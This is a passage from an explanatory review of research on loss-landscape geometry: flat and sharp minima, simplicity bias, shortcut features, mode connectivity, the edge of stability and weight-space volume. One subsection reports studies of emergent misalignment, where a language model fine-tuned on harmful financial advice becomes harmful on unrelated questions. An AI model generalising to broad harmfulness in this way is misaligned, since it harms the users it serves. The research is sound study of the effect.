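To check that this bias matters, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, which makes complex functions more likely in networks with tanh units (these use a smooth S-shaped function in place of the ReLU). They trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made considerably more errors. On very complex targets, both did badly. Multiplying the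 random-weight probabilities by a term for how well functions of each complexity fit the data also gave a good prediction of the functions that SGD found. Much of the preference for simple functions in training therefore seems to come from the architecture and the starting weights.

Scimeca and colleagues used this theory to explain why colour solutions are so abundant. But abundance and flatness are different properties. *P*(*f*) adds up all the weight settings that compute *f*, wherever they are, while curvature describes the landscape at one point. A function could be common because it occupies one wide region or many narrow ones. Moving a network to a sharper point that computes the same function doesn't change *P*(*f*), since both points already count towards it. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) found that flatness can correlate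 with generalisation, but that *P*(*f*) predicts it much more robustly.

In another theory, the noise in training affects which features a network learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for different features, and that the training examples strengthen or weaken these subnetworks. Under this assumption, gradient descent on the full data set favours shortcuts, while SGD with small batches favours the correct features. In the experiments by Keskar and colleagues, small batches led to flatter minima. Together, these results would associate flat minima with the correct features, the opposite of what Scimeca and colleagues reported.

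### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that one kind of complex function requires a sharp minimum in transformers. They studied functions that take a string of *n* bits and return yes or no. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings.

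| Function | Answer depends on | Average sensitivity, about 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | whether the number of ones is even | 100 |
| MAJORITY | whether there are more ones than zeros | about 8 |
| FIRST | the first bit | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness as the average squared change in the output, which is 1 or −1, after a small random change to the weights. For long strings, they proved that

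sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity / *n*) − a small term

The small term shrinks as the network gets wider. For PARITY, the right-hand side is close to 1 however small the change to the weights, so on long enough strings almost any change ruins the network's performance. For MAJORITY and FIRST, the right-hand side approaches zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

PARITY is fragile because of how a transformer combines its inputs. Attention averages over the whole string, so changing one bit out of *n* typically moves the average by only about 1/*n*. The network must amplify this small difference to change its answer, and it can do so through layer normalisation, which divides activations by their spread. A tiny spread produces huge amplification, but a slight change to the weights can increase the spread and remove that amplification.

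Experiments agreed with the theorem. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on part of a random function of ten bits and used the models' predictions to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained to compute them ended at flatter minima. When a transformer could output the parity of each successive part of the string as an intermediate step, its minimum stayed flat even for strings of about 300 bits.

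This is the strongest evidence that flat minima exclude some complex functions. It doesn't show that simple functions have flat minima, since rescaling can put any function at a sharp point. It also doesn't separate shortcuts from the features we want. Depending on the task, looking only at the first bit could be the shortcut and taking a majority the intended solution, or the reverse, and neither function is sensitive enough for the theorem to apply. Hahn and Rofin note that low sensitivity isn't necessarily an advantage on real data, and that their proof describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it.

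Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, for long enough inputs, almost every random setting of a transformer's weights has some strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. PARITY has no such strings, and neither does FIRST, because flipping the first bit always changes its answer. The weights that compute either function at all lengths therefore take up zero volume. Yet transformers reliably learn FIRST on strings of moderate length, so a function can have zero volume in the limit and still be easy to learn in practice.

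### Features can change as the data grow

Simplicity bias is not a fixed preference for one feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used the minimum description length principle, the starting point of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument, to predict when a network will change features. For *N* training examples,

total bits = bits to describe the model + *N* × bits to correct each label

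Suppose a model that uses a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.5 bits to correct each label, while a model that uses the right feature takes 5,000 bits and 0.1 bits. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 1,500 and 5,100 bits, so the shortcut gives the shorter total description. With 10,000 examples, both total 6,000 bits, and beyond that the right feature gives the shorter one. If two features predict the labels equally well, as in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, the corrections take the same number of bits for both, so the simpler feature gives the shorter total with any amount of data.

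They tested the idea by training networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits as small or large numbers. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the label. In a second set of experiments, each picture carried a watermark, a pattern of pixels that identified its source. The watermarks helped a great deal on the training data, but to use them a network had to memorise many patterns.

As the amount of data grew, networks in the first set of experiments switched from using colour, a shortcut, to using the digit's shape. In the second set, they switched from the digit to the watermark, a shortcut that is useless on pictures from a new source. The first switch happened with less data when colour was less reliable, and the second took more data when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

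That figure is impressive, but the prediction relies on measurements of similar networks. To estimate how many bits a feature requires, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that feature was useful, and added up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. A "simple" feature here is one that networks learn from few examples. The theory also treats the features as completely separate, so it predicts a sudden switch, but real networks switched gradually.

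The result concerns simplicity and doesn't show whether the networks also moved to sharper minima when they switched from colour to shape. Such a move would fit the finding by Fan and colleagues that more data can lead to sharper minima with better accuracy.

### Changing the architecture's preference

If the architecture causes simplicity bias, changing the architecture should change which features a network uses. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by replacing the ReLU with a learned activation function, defined by about 50 points joined by straight lines. They repeatedly trained a network with this function and adjusted the points to improve the network's score on a separate validation set.

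To test shortcuts, the researchers used images that combine a handwritten digit with a small photograph, where either part predicts the label. Networks with ReLUs relied on the digit and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned two activation functions, one using validation images in which only the photograph mattered and the other using images in which only the digit mattered. Networks trained on the same ambiguous images relied more on the photograph with the first function and more on the digit with the second.

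The change was incomplete, as accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs with an unambiguous label. With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler feature. The method also needs validation images that identify the right feature, and that information is often missing.

Teney and colleagues randomly changed the weights of models trained on tabular data and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how much they varied between data points. The functions around their most accurate model were much more complex than the model itself. So even if flat minima hold simple features in ReLU networks, they may not in other architectures. Training with SAM is another way to test the association, since it should strengthen simple shortcuts if flat minima favour them.

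### Narrow and general misalignment

A similar ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A model fine-tuned on harmful financial advice could fit the examples by learning to give bad advice only about money, or by learning to be harmful in general. Such models often become harmful on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This may be because "be harmful" is a simpler rule than "be harmful, but only about money".

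Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful alternative by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping that some runs would end at a different minimum. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other. The differences were small, and shrank as the researchers used more test questions. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or separate minima that produce the same broad misalignment.

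## The view that it matters which basin a network is in, not how wide it is

Two networks can sit at equally flat minima and still use different features. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) took language models that scored almost the same on ordinary test data and tested whether a barrier of higher loss separated them. A model's side of the barrier predicted its use of a shortcut much better than the model's sharpness did.

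### One hundred copies of BERT

The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether models do this just by comparing words. Two of its sentence pairs show the idea:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer |
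|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | implied |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | not implied |

A model that answers "implied" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis gets the first pair right and the second wrong. This shortcut works well on MNLI, a standard training set, where 2,158 examples support it and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could treat these cases as a simple exception.

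HANS also tests two narrower shortcuts. One assumes that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, and the other that it implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. HANS has 10,000 pairs for each of the three shortcuts, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copies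 did poorly.

The researchers suggested that the loss landscape has many minima that are equally attractive to training. Juneja and colleagues tested this idea on the same 100 models by measuring the loss at points between them in weight space.

### The straight line between two networks

Linear interpolation mixes the weights of two networks *A* and *B*:

weights(α) = α*A* + (1 − α)*B*

As α goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from *B* to *A*. The barrier height is the most by which the loss on this line exceeds the same mixture of the two networks' own losses:

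barrier height = largest value over α of loss(α*A* + (1 − α)*B*) − [α × loss(*A*) + (1 − α) × loss(*B*)]

If this is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected.

Two equally flat solutions that use different features can have a barrier between them. If the features in the earlier two-layer network have equal size, its output on the training photographs is *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(output − 1)². With the weights in the order (*u*₁, *v*₁, *u*₂, *v*₂), the solution (1, 1, 0, 0) uses only the animal and (0, 0, 1, 1) uses only the background. The top curvature is 2 at both, so they are equally flat. Halfway along the straight line between them, all four weights are ½, so the output is ½ and the loss has risen from 0 to 0.125.

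There is also a path around it, given by *u*₁ = *v*₁ = cos *t* and *u*₂ = *v*₂ = sin *t*. Along this path the output is cos²*t* + sin²*t* = 1, so the loss stays at zero.

Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure than barrier height:

convexity gap = largest barrier height between any two points on the line from *A* to *B*

Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line between two networks is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, with straight segments in between. The barrier height between the two ends is zero, because the loss never rises above 0.5. But the loss rises by 0.2 between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.2. With further training, the networks at the two ends could descend into different dips.

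They also defined a basin more narrowly than usual. In their ε-convex basin, the loss of any weighted average of the networks is at most ε above the same weighted average of their losses. Two networks can therefore be in separate basins by this definition but still in one connected region of low loss.

### Two clusters

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected to each other, but there were barriers between the two groups. These barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI examples.

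They then measured the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 models and applied spectral clustering, which groups items by how close they are. This gave one cluster of 88 models and one of 12.

| Average accuracy | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| New MNLI examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, where word overlap gives the wrong answer | 30.1% | 9.6% |

They concluded that the larger cluster uses syntax and the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. However, the larger cluster has a shortcut of its own. Its models tended to do worse on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", where the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. This is a little puzzling, because a model that only checked for shared words would get those pairs wrong too. Both descriptions of the clusters are probably rough.

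A model's position relative to the centres of the two clusters predicted its HANS accuracy well. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.65 when the researchers measured each convexity gap on 256 examples, and was stronger with 512. Using barrier height instead reduced the magnitude to 0.49. Sharpness, measured with the method of Keskar and colleagues, was a poor predictor.

All the models started from the same pretrained weights, so differences in how the weights are written are probably less of a problem here than usual. But this was only one measure of sharpness, at one step size. (Other researchers later measured sharpness on these models in other ways, which matters for the question of out-of-distribution data.)

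Mixing two models from the smaller cluster often lowered the loss on HANS considerably, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. So that basin seems to contain better models than the ones training found.

### Paraphrases and drift

The researchers repeated the experiment on a paraphrase task, in which a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They fine-tuned 100 more copies of BERT and tested them on PAWS, a set of pairs in which reordering the words may have changed the meaning. The models again formed two clusters, and a model's cluster predicted its PAWS score.

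The difference was small, though. The average F1 score, which combines missed paraphrases and false alarms, was 0.436 on PAWS in the larger cluster and 0.424 in the smaller one. On ordinary questions, the averages were 0.879 and 0.872. Relative to the spread within the larger cluster, the ordinary test separated the clusters more clearly than PAWS did, so it is less clear than with MNLI that these clusters differ in their use of word order.

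In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models were in one basin. The remaining model did best on sentences from new sources.

Juneja and colleagues also followed the paraphrase models during fine-tuning, to see whether the weaker ones needed more time. Some models near the edge of the smaller cluster moved towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further in. This suggests one could predict a model's eventual shortcut before training ends, at least when the model is not close to the edge of its cluster.

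### Other explanations for the clusters

The clusters also differ in in-distribution accuracy, so the smaller one might simply contain slightly worse models. On MNLI the gap between the two averages is half a percentage point, but that is 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster. The gap on HANS is 1.9 standard deviations. Juneja and colleagues instead looked at how much the clusters overlap. Every model in the smaller cluster was at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, compared with at least 1 on MNLI. They also noted that models with higher MNLI accuracy did worse on the complete-clause pairs, which general quality would not explain. Their argument is reasonable, but 12 models are not many, and on the paraphrase task they themselves thought that PAWS might not capture the real difference between the clusters.

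Curved paths also complicate this view. The researchers easily found paths of nearly constant loss between the two clusters, like the circular path in the small example. The models along much of these paths did badly on HANS. So if anything matters, it is a network's position within the connected region, as with the paths that Scimeca and colleagues found.

Grouping the models by plain distance between their weights also produced strong clusters that predicted HANS accuracy. The barriers might keep the groups apart while distance determines a model's behaviour, or they might simply be larger between models that are further apart. The gap grew with distance at different rates within and between clusters, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

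The pattern also depends on the model and the training method. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, did better on HANS and showed no clear clusters. Training BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole model removed most of the clustering.

### Where the two groups differ

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers responsible. They took the ten BERT models that did best on the word-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, a technique called stitching. If both models represent sentences the same way where they are joined, the combined model should still work.

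When they joined two networks at an early layer, accuracy on MNLI hardly fell for any pair. When they joined them after the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, models from the same group still worked together, but models from different groups did not. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the patterns of activations in two networks, separated the groups at the same depth. Both tests used only MNLI data.

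The copies therefore seem to share most of their features and differ in how the last few layers use them. This is plausible for models that start from the same pretrained weights, but it may not be typical of shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of a vision model was responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers usually helped encode the misleading feature, while later layers lost the useful one.

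### Do barriers mean different features?

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) made a more general claim in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, using image classifiers. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. For example, a network that identifies cows by their shape is mechanistically dissimilar to one that uses the grass around them, because replacing the grass with sand affects only the second network's loss.

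They conjectured that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if their minima are not linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries of the weights. They proved this for a simplified model with one hidden layer and tested it in larger networks.

In one test, they added a small box to photographs from ten classes, and the box's position indicated the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it used the photograph. The researchers could join the two kinds of network by a simple curve of low loss, as Scimeca and colleagues had done for colour and shape, but not by a straight line, even after reordering the neurons.

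They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and went back to using the box whenever one appeared. With a large learning rate, a barrier separated the new network from the original, and the new network ignored the box. A large learning rate has many other effects, so this result alone doesn't show that crossing a barrier changed the features.

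Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), deliberately creates a barrier. The loss has three terms. The first rewards correct answers on a small set of clean images. The second pushes the loss towards a fixed high value at random points on the line back to the original network. The third makes the network's average internal representation of each class the same with and without the box. The table gives results for networks trained with boxes in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean ones.

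| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning (medium learning rate) | CBFT |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box for the right class, photograph from another | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The other rows show that the network still follows the box after ordinary fine-tuning, even though it does well on images without boxes. CBFT almost completely removes this reliance. It worked less well on 100 classes when 90% of the training images contained the cue, and networks in that setting still scored 46.0% with the wrong photograph. CBFT needed both extra terms to get good results, and the third term directly targets the box. So the barrier may help a network leave its old solution, but it doesn't select the right feature.

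The conjecture also works in only one direction. Lubana and colleagues point out that networks using different features can be linearly connected, though they expect this mainly when the two features are about equally complex. In the original one-layer cow-and-camel model, for example, the loss is zero all along the line between the solution that uses the animal and the one that uses the background. The absence of a barrier is therefore not evidence that two networks use the same features.

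### Barriers from the order of the neurons

A barrier can also appear between two copies of the same function. In the two-layer example, suppose both hidden units read the animal feature. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) then compute the same function with the units swapped, but the loss halfway between them is still 0.125. Lubana and colleagues therefore had to exclude symmetries.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that differences in the order of neurons explain all such barriers between networks trained by SGD. If so, separately trained networks would share one basin once we match up their neurons. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first successful demonstrations needed layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, though later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation.

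Transformers have more symmetries than reordering, as the rotations of queries and keys showed. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained transformers from different random starting points and measured the barriers before and after aligning them:

| Alignment | Barrier, small image transformer | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
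| Learned reordering | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Most of the barrier between these networks arose because different weights can compute the same function. Lubana and colleagues had thought that symmetries other than reordering neurons were unlikely to matter much, but that now looks wrong for transformers.

The objection is probably less serious for the BERT models. They share their pretrained weights, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that a shared early stage of training is one of the usual conditions for linear connectivity. Juneja and colleagues tried to match neurons between the models and found that the best match left them in their original order. They did not test rotations, but centred kernel alignment, which is unaffected by rotating a network's activations, still separated the two groups. So differences in neuron order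 or rotation are unlikely to explain the clusters.

### Larger models

Whether different random seeds lead to different basins depends on how early in training the runs start to differ. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of copies of a network on the same batches after slightly changing one copy. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the final networks, but the same change later was not. Pretrained networks were far more stable, but this varied between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Longer pretraining therefore may not be why RoBERTa had no clusters.

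Some evidence suggests that seeds matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models grew more alike again late in pretraining, while those of smaller ones never did. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) took pairs of versions of 18 models, trained for the same behaviour with different seeds, and tested points on the straight line between them. At the worst point, a median of 98% of the gain from training remained. This may be a counterexample to separate basins, but it is not a direct one, because if the training data leave little doubt about the intended rule, models trained with different seeds are less likely to learn different rules than they were with MNLI.

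Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, found both patterns in language models with 8 or 9 billion weights. They trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, on the same task in English and in another language, then used the other language to test points on the line between the two adapters. The pairs were almost always connected for language inference and question answering, but none of the four mathematics pairs that qualified for the test was connected.

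In two of those four, accuracy dipped between the adapters. In the other two, it rose steadily from the English adapter to the other adapter, and the researchers counted them as disconnected because the English adapter did worse. Their definition of connectivity therefore includes part of what connectivity is supposed to explain. Training only the first or middle third of the layers on 500 more examples connected most of the pairs, while training the last third did little. This is the opposite of the BERT result, where the difference was in the last layers.

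A wide basin may still help a model keep its abilities during fine-tuning, even if its width doesn't reveal which shortcut the model uses. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) define a basin as the region where random changes to the weights barely affect a model's performance. They found that larger models have larger basins, and derived a limit, based on basin size, on how much any fine-tuning can damage existing abilities.

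Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, attribute differences between seeds to the features the models learn. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on cities from different parts. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed.

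To test the cause, they trained two poor models to imitate the internal representations of a good one. The poor models' accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28% and 27%. Imitating the good model's outputs instead had no such effect. A similar transfer worked in Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million weights, but only from the deeper layers. These results can't explain the BERT clusters, because those models all had the same pretraining. But they are more direct evidence about features than a barrier is, since changing the representation changed the out-of-distribution accuracy.

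## Whether training seeks out flat minima

Flatness can explain which features a network learns only if training favours flat minima. It might, because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate. Flat minima also take up more of weight space, so training may be more likely to reach them.

### The stability limit

Take one weight with loss ½*hw*², so that the curvature is *h* and the gradient is *hw*. With learning rate *s*, one step of gradient descent gives

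new *w* = *w* − *s* × *hw* = (1 − *sh*) × *w*

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − *sh* lies between −1 and 1, which requires

*h* < 2/*s*

For a learning rate of 0.03, the limit is about 67. On the wide parabola from earlier, with curvature 1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.97, so it slowly approaches zero. On the narrow one, with curvature 100, each step multiplies it by −2. A weight that starts at 0.01 goes to −0.02, then 0.04, then −0.08, moving away from zero however close it starts. With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like its own parabola near a minimum, so the top eigenvalue has to be below 2/*s*.

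On a true parabola the weight would grow without bound. In a network the curvature varies from place to place, so the run can reach a flatter minimum instead. For example, a two-weight network with output *w*₁*w*₂ and target 1, trained with a learning rate of 0.1, has a curvature limit of 20. A run that starts at (5, 0.21) is right next to a minimum with a curvature of about 25. The loss starts at 0.001 but climbs above 8 as *w*₂ swings back and forth across the valley. The swings also shrink *w*₁, and within 20 steps the weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is about 13. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* shows a similar run leaving a sharp minimum and moving along the valley, both with and without momentum.

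Training has only rebalanced the layers, though, so the network computes the same function at both minima. The same is true of all the deep linear networks in that paper's main analysis, where the data are varied enough that only one function minimises the loss. For stability to affect features, the limit has to rule out every set of weights that computes one of the competing functions. This is possible because even a function's flattest minimum has some curvature. In a linear network with *m* layers that amplifies inputs by a maximum factor of 1, the flattest minimum has a top curvature of 2*m* under squared error. With ten layers, a learning rate above 0.1 makes all of that function's minima unstable.

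### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can't stay where the curvature is above the limit, but that doesn't mean it moves toward flat places, and it often moves toward sharper ones. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when each step uses all the training data, the top curvature tends to rise during training, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reaches about 2/*s* and hovers there. The loss then goes up and down over short stretches but keeps falling over longer ones. They named this the edge of stability, and according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), they documented it across architectures, data sets and loss functions.

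A lower learning rate lets training reach sharper regions of the loss. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that progressive sharpening happens only when the curvature starts below the level at which it would stabilise, so a network that starts out too sharp for its learning rate does not sharpen further.

The run doesn't diverge once it reaches the limit, because large swings across a valley tend to push the weights towards lower curvature, as in the two-weight network. As *Edge Flow* (2026) describes, progressive sharpening then raises the curvature again, and the cycle produces repeated spikes in the loss.

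Even one weight can hover in this way. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a loss with curvature 3*x*² − 1, such as ¼(*x*² − 1)². The curvature at the minimum *x* = 1 is 2, so a learning rate above 1 makes it unstable. At 1.1, the weight neither converges nor diverges, but ends up jumping between about 0.81 and 1.12. The curvature at these points is 0.99 and 2.74 respectively, on either side of the stability limit of 1.82.

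The exact limit depends on the optimiser. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raises it to (2 + 2μ)/*s*, where μ is the share carried over. With μ = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/*s*. Adam gives each weight its own step size, so its limit applies to a Hessian rescaled in the same way. *The Road Taken* (2026) trained one network with several full-batch optimisers and found systematic deviations from the predicted limits, but a further correction removed most of them.

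### What noise adds

Small batches make the limit stricter because the curvature differs from batch to batch. Suppose a minimum fits every example exactly, but along some direction half the examples have curvature 0 and the other half have curvature 10. The average is 5. With a learning rate of 0.3 the limit is 6.7, so full-batch gradient descent is stable. If each step uses one random example instead, it multiplies the distance from the minimum by either 1 or −2, and the squared distance grows by a factor of 2.5 on average. For random batches of *B* examples, the average squared distance shrinks only if

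mean curvature + (variance of curvature) / (*B* × mean curvature) < 2/*s*

In this example, the left side is 10 for batches of one and 6.25 for batches of four, so batches of four are just large enough. This would help explain why Keskar and colleagues found flatter minima with small batches.

The formula also connects noise to features. If a network has memorised one of 50,000 examples, there may be a direction that only that example uses. If the example has curvature *H* along this direction, the average curvature is *H*/50,000, so full-batch training is stable for *H* up to 100,000/*s*. With batches of one, *H* has to be below 2/*s*. Noise therefore discourages steep memorised features much more than the average curvature would suggest. But it does little against a shortcut that all the examples share. If every cow stands on grass, the curvature along the grass feature may hardly vary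 between examples, so the extra term is close to zero.

### When the learning rate changes the feature

In the earlier network with a strong and a weak feature, the output is 2*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ and the target is 1. Using only the strong feature gives a curvature of 4, and using only the weak one gives 2.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.01. While the output is close to zero, each step multiplies the strong feature's weights by about 1 + 2*s* and the weak feature's weights by about 1 + *s*. Because its weights grow faster, the strong feature supplies 99.3% of the output by the time the network fits the target with very small steps, even though its minimum is sharper.

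At a learning rate of 0.6, the curvature limit is 3.33. The strong feature's minimum is now unstable, and rebalancing the weights can't help because 4 is already the lowest curvature for that function. The weak feature's minimum is stable, but training from the same starting point doesn't reach it. The strong feature still grows first, and after six steps the output overshoots the target. The strong feature's weights then swing back and forth while the weak feature's weights grow by about 5% every two steps. When a share *p* of the output comes from the strong feature, the curvature is 2 + 2*p*, which is below 3.33 only if *p* is less than two-thirds. The swings die out once the share has fallen a little below that.

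So the learning rate can change which features a network relies on, at least in a model this small. If the strong feature is the grass, a high learning rate makes the network use the animal more, but nearly two-thirds of the output still comes from the grass, so the network would call a cow on a beach a camel. If the strong feature is the animal, the same learning rate makes the network worse, because the stability limit works the same way whether the strong feature is a shortcut or a good feature.

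### Room in weight space

The other possible advantage of flat minima is their size. Widths multiply across directions, so in a network with a million weights, a minimum that is 1% wider in every direction has about 10 to the power 4,300 times the volume. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions that generalise well because they take up far more of weight space than solutions that generalise badly. If so, the search method matters much less than the architecture.

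Volume and curvature can favour different features. If we draw each of the four weights in the two-feature network at random between −1 and 1, and keep only the settings with an output very close to 1, the strong feature supplies more than half of the output in about 81% of them. The strong feature alone can reach the target with weights of 0.71, while the weak feature alone needs both its weights at the edge of the range. So the strong feature has more volume here despite its sharper minimum, while the stability limit at a high learning rate favours the weak feature.

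Huang and colleagues measured the volumes of the ordinary and poisoned minima described earlier. From each minimum they moved in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance *r* at which the loss crossed a cutoff. The volume is then

volume = volume of a ball of radius 1 × average of *r*ᴺ

On the photographs of house numbers, basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of one used on another task, an average difference in width of only 9% is enough to produce a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude. On the toy spiral problem, there were poisoned minima close to every point checked along the path of SGD, but training still missed these bad solutions.

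The average in this formula is very hard to estimate because a few unusually long directions dominate it. Suppose half of a basin's directions have a half-width of 1 and the other half have 0.1. The true volume depends on the geometric mean of the half-widths, 0.32. But a random direction mixes all of them, and the narrow ones make it reach the basin's edge at a distance of about 0.14. With 1,000 weights, the typical estimate is too small by about 350 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose showed that for real networks the error is usually millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced it by sampling flatter directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

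The smaller volume of overfitted networks also depended on when it was measured. In an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, a poisoned network had a larger volume than an ordinary one for much of training. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on new images got much worse.

Rescaling affects this kind of volume less than it affects curvature. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing another's by α stretches some directions and squeezes others. The two effects cancel if the layers have the same number of weights; otherwise, the volume changes.

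These comparisons don't test whether volume determines where training ends. A large region of low loss may be hard to reach from the usual starting weights, and many downhill paths may lead to a small one.

### Guessing instead of training

A more direct test removes gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits all the training data. If volume explains generalisation, these networks should do about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

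The method works only for tiny training sets, because a classifier that guesses at random between two classes gets all 32 examples right about once in 4 billion attempts. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 images from two classes, and a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They compared guessed and trained networks whose training loss was similar after correcting for the size of the weights, and found similar test accuracy. They noted that SGD would look much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

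Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn them between −1 and 1, which is unusually large. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss almost vanishes as soon as the labels are right, and SGD stops improving. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein got the following average test accuracies:

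- guess and check: 82.8%
- SGD from the large starting weights: 83.6%
- SGD from standard starting weights: 96.3%

The size of the starting weights makes no difference to guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its labels. Peleg and Hein also started SGD at guessed networks that already fitted the data, and in almost all cases it moved to weights with better test accuracy. So the best solutions must occupy a small part of the volume, at least with so few examples, and gradient descent still finds them. Widening the network improved the results of SGD but left those of guessing about the same. Deeper networks did worse under guessing and no better under SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

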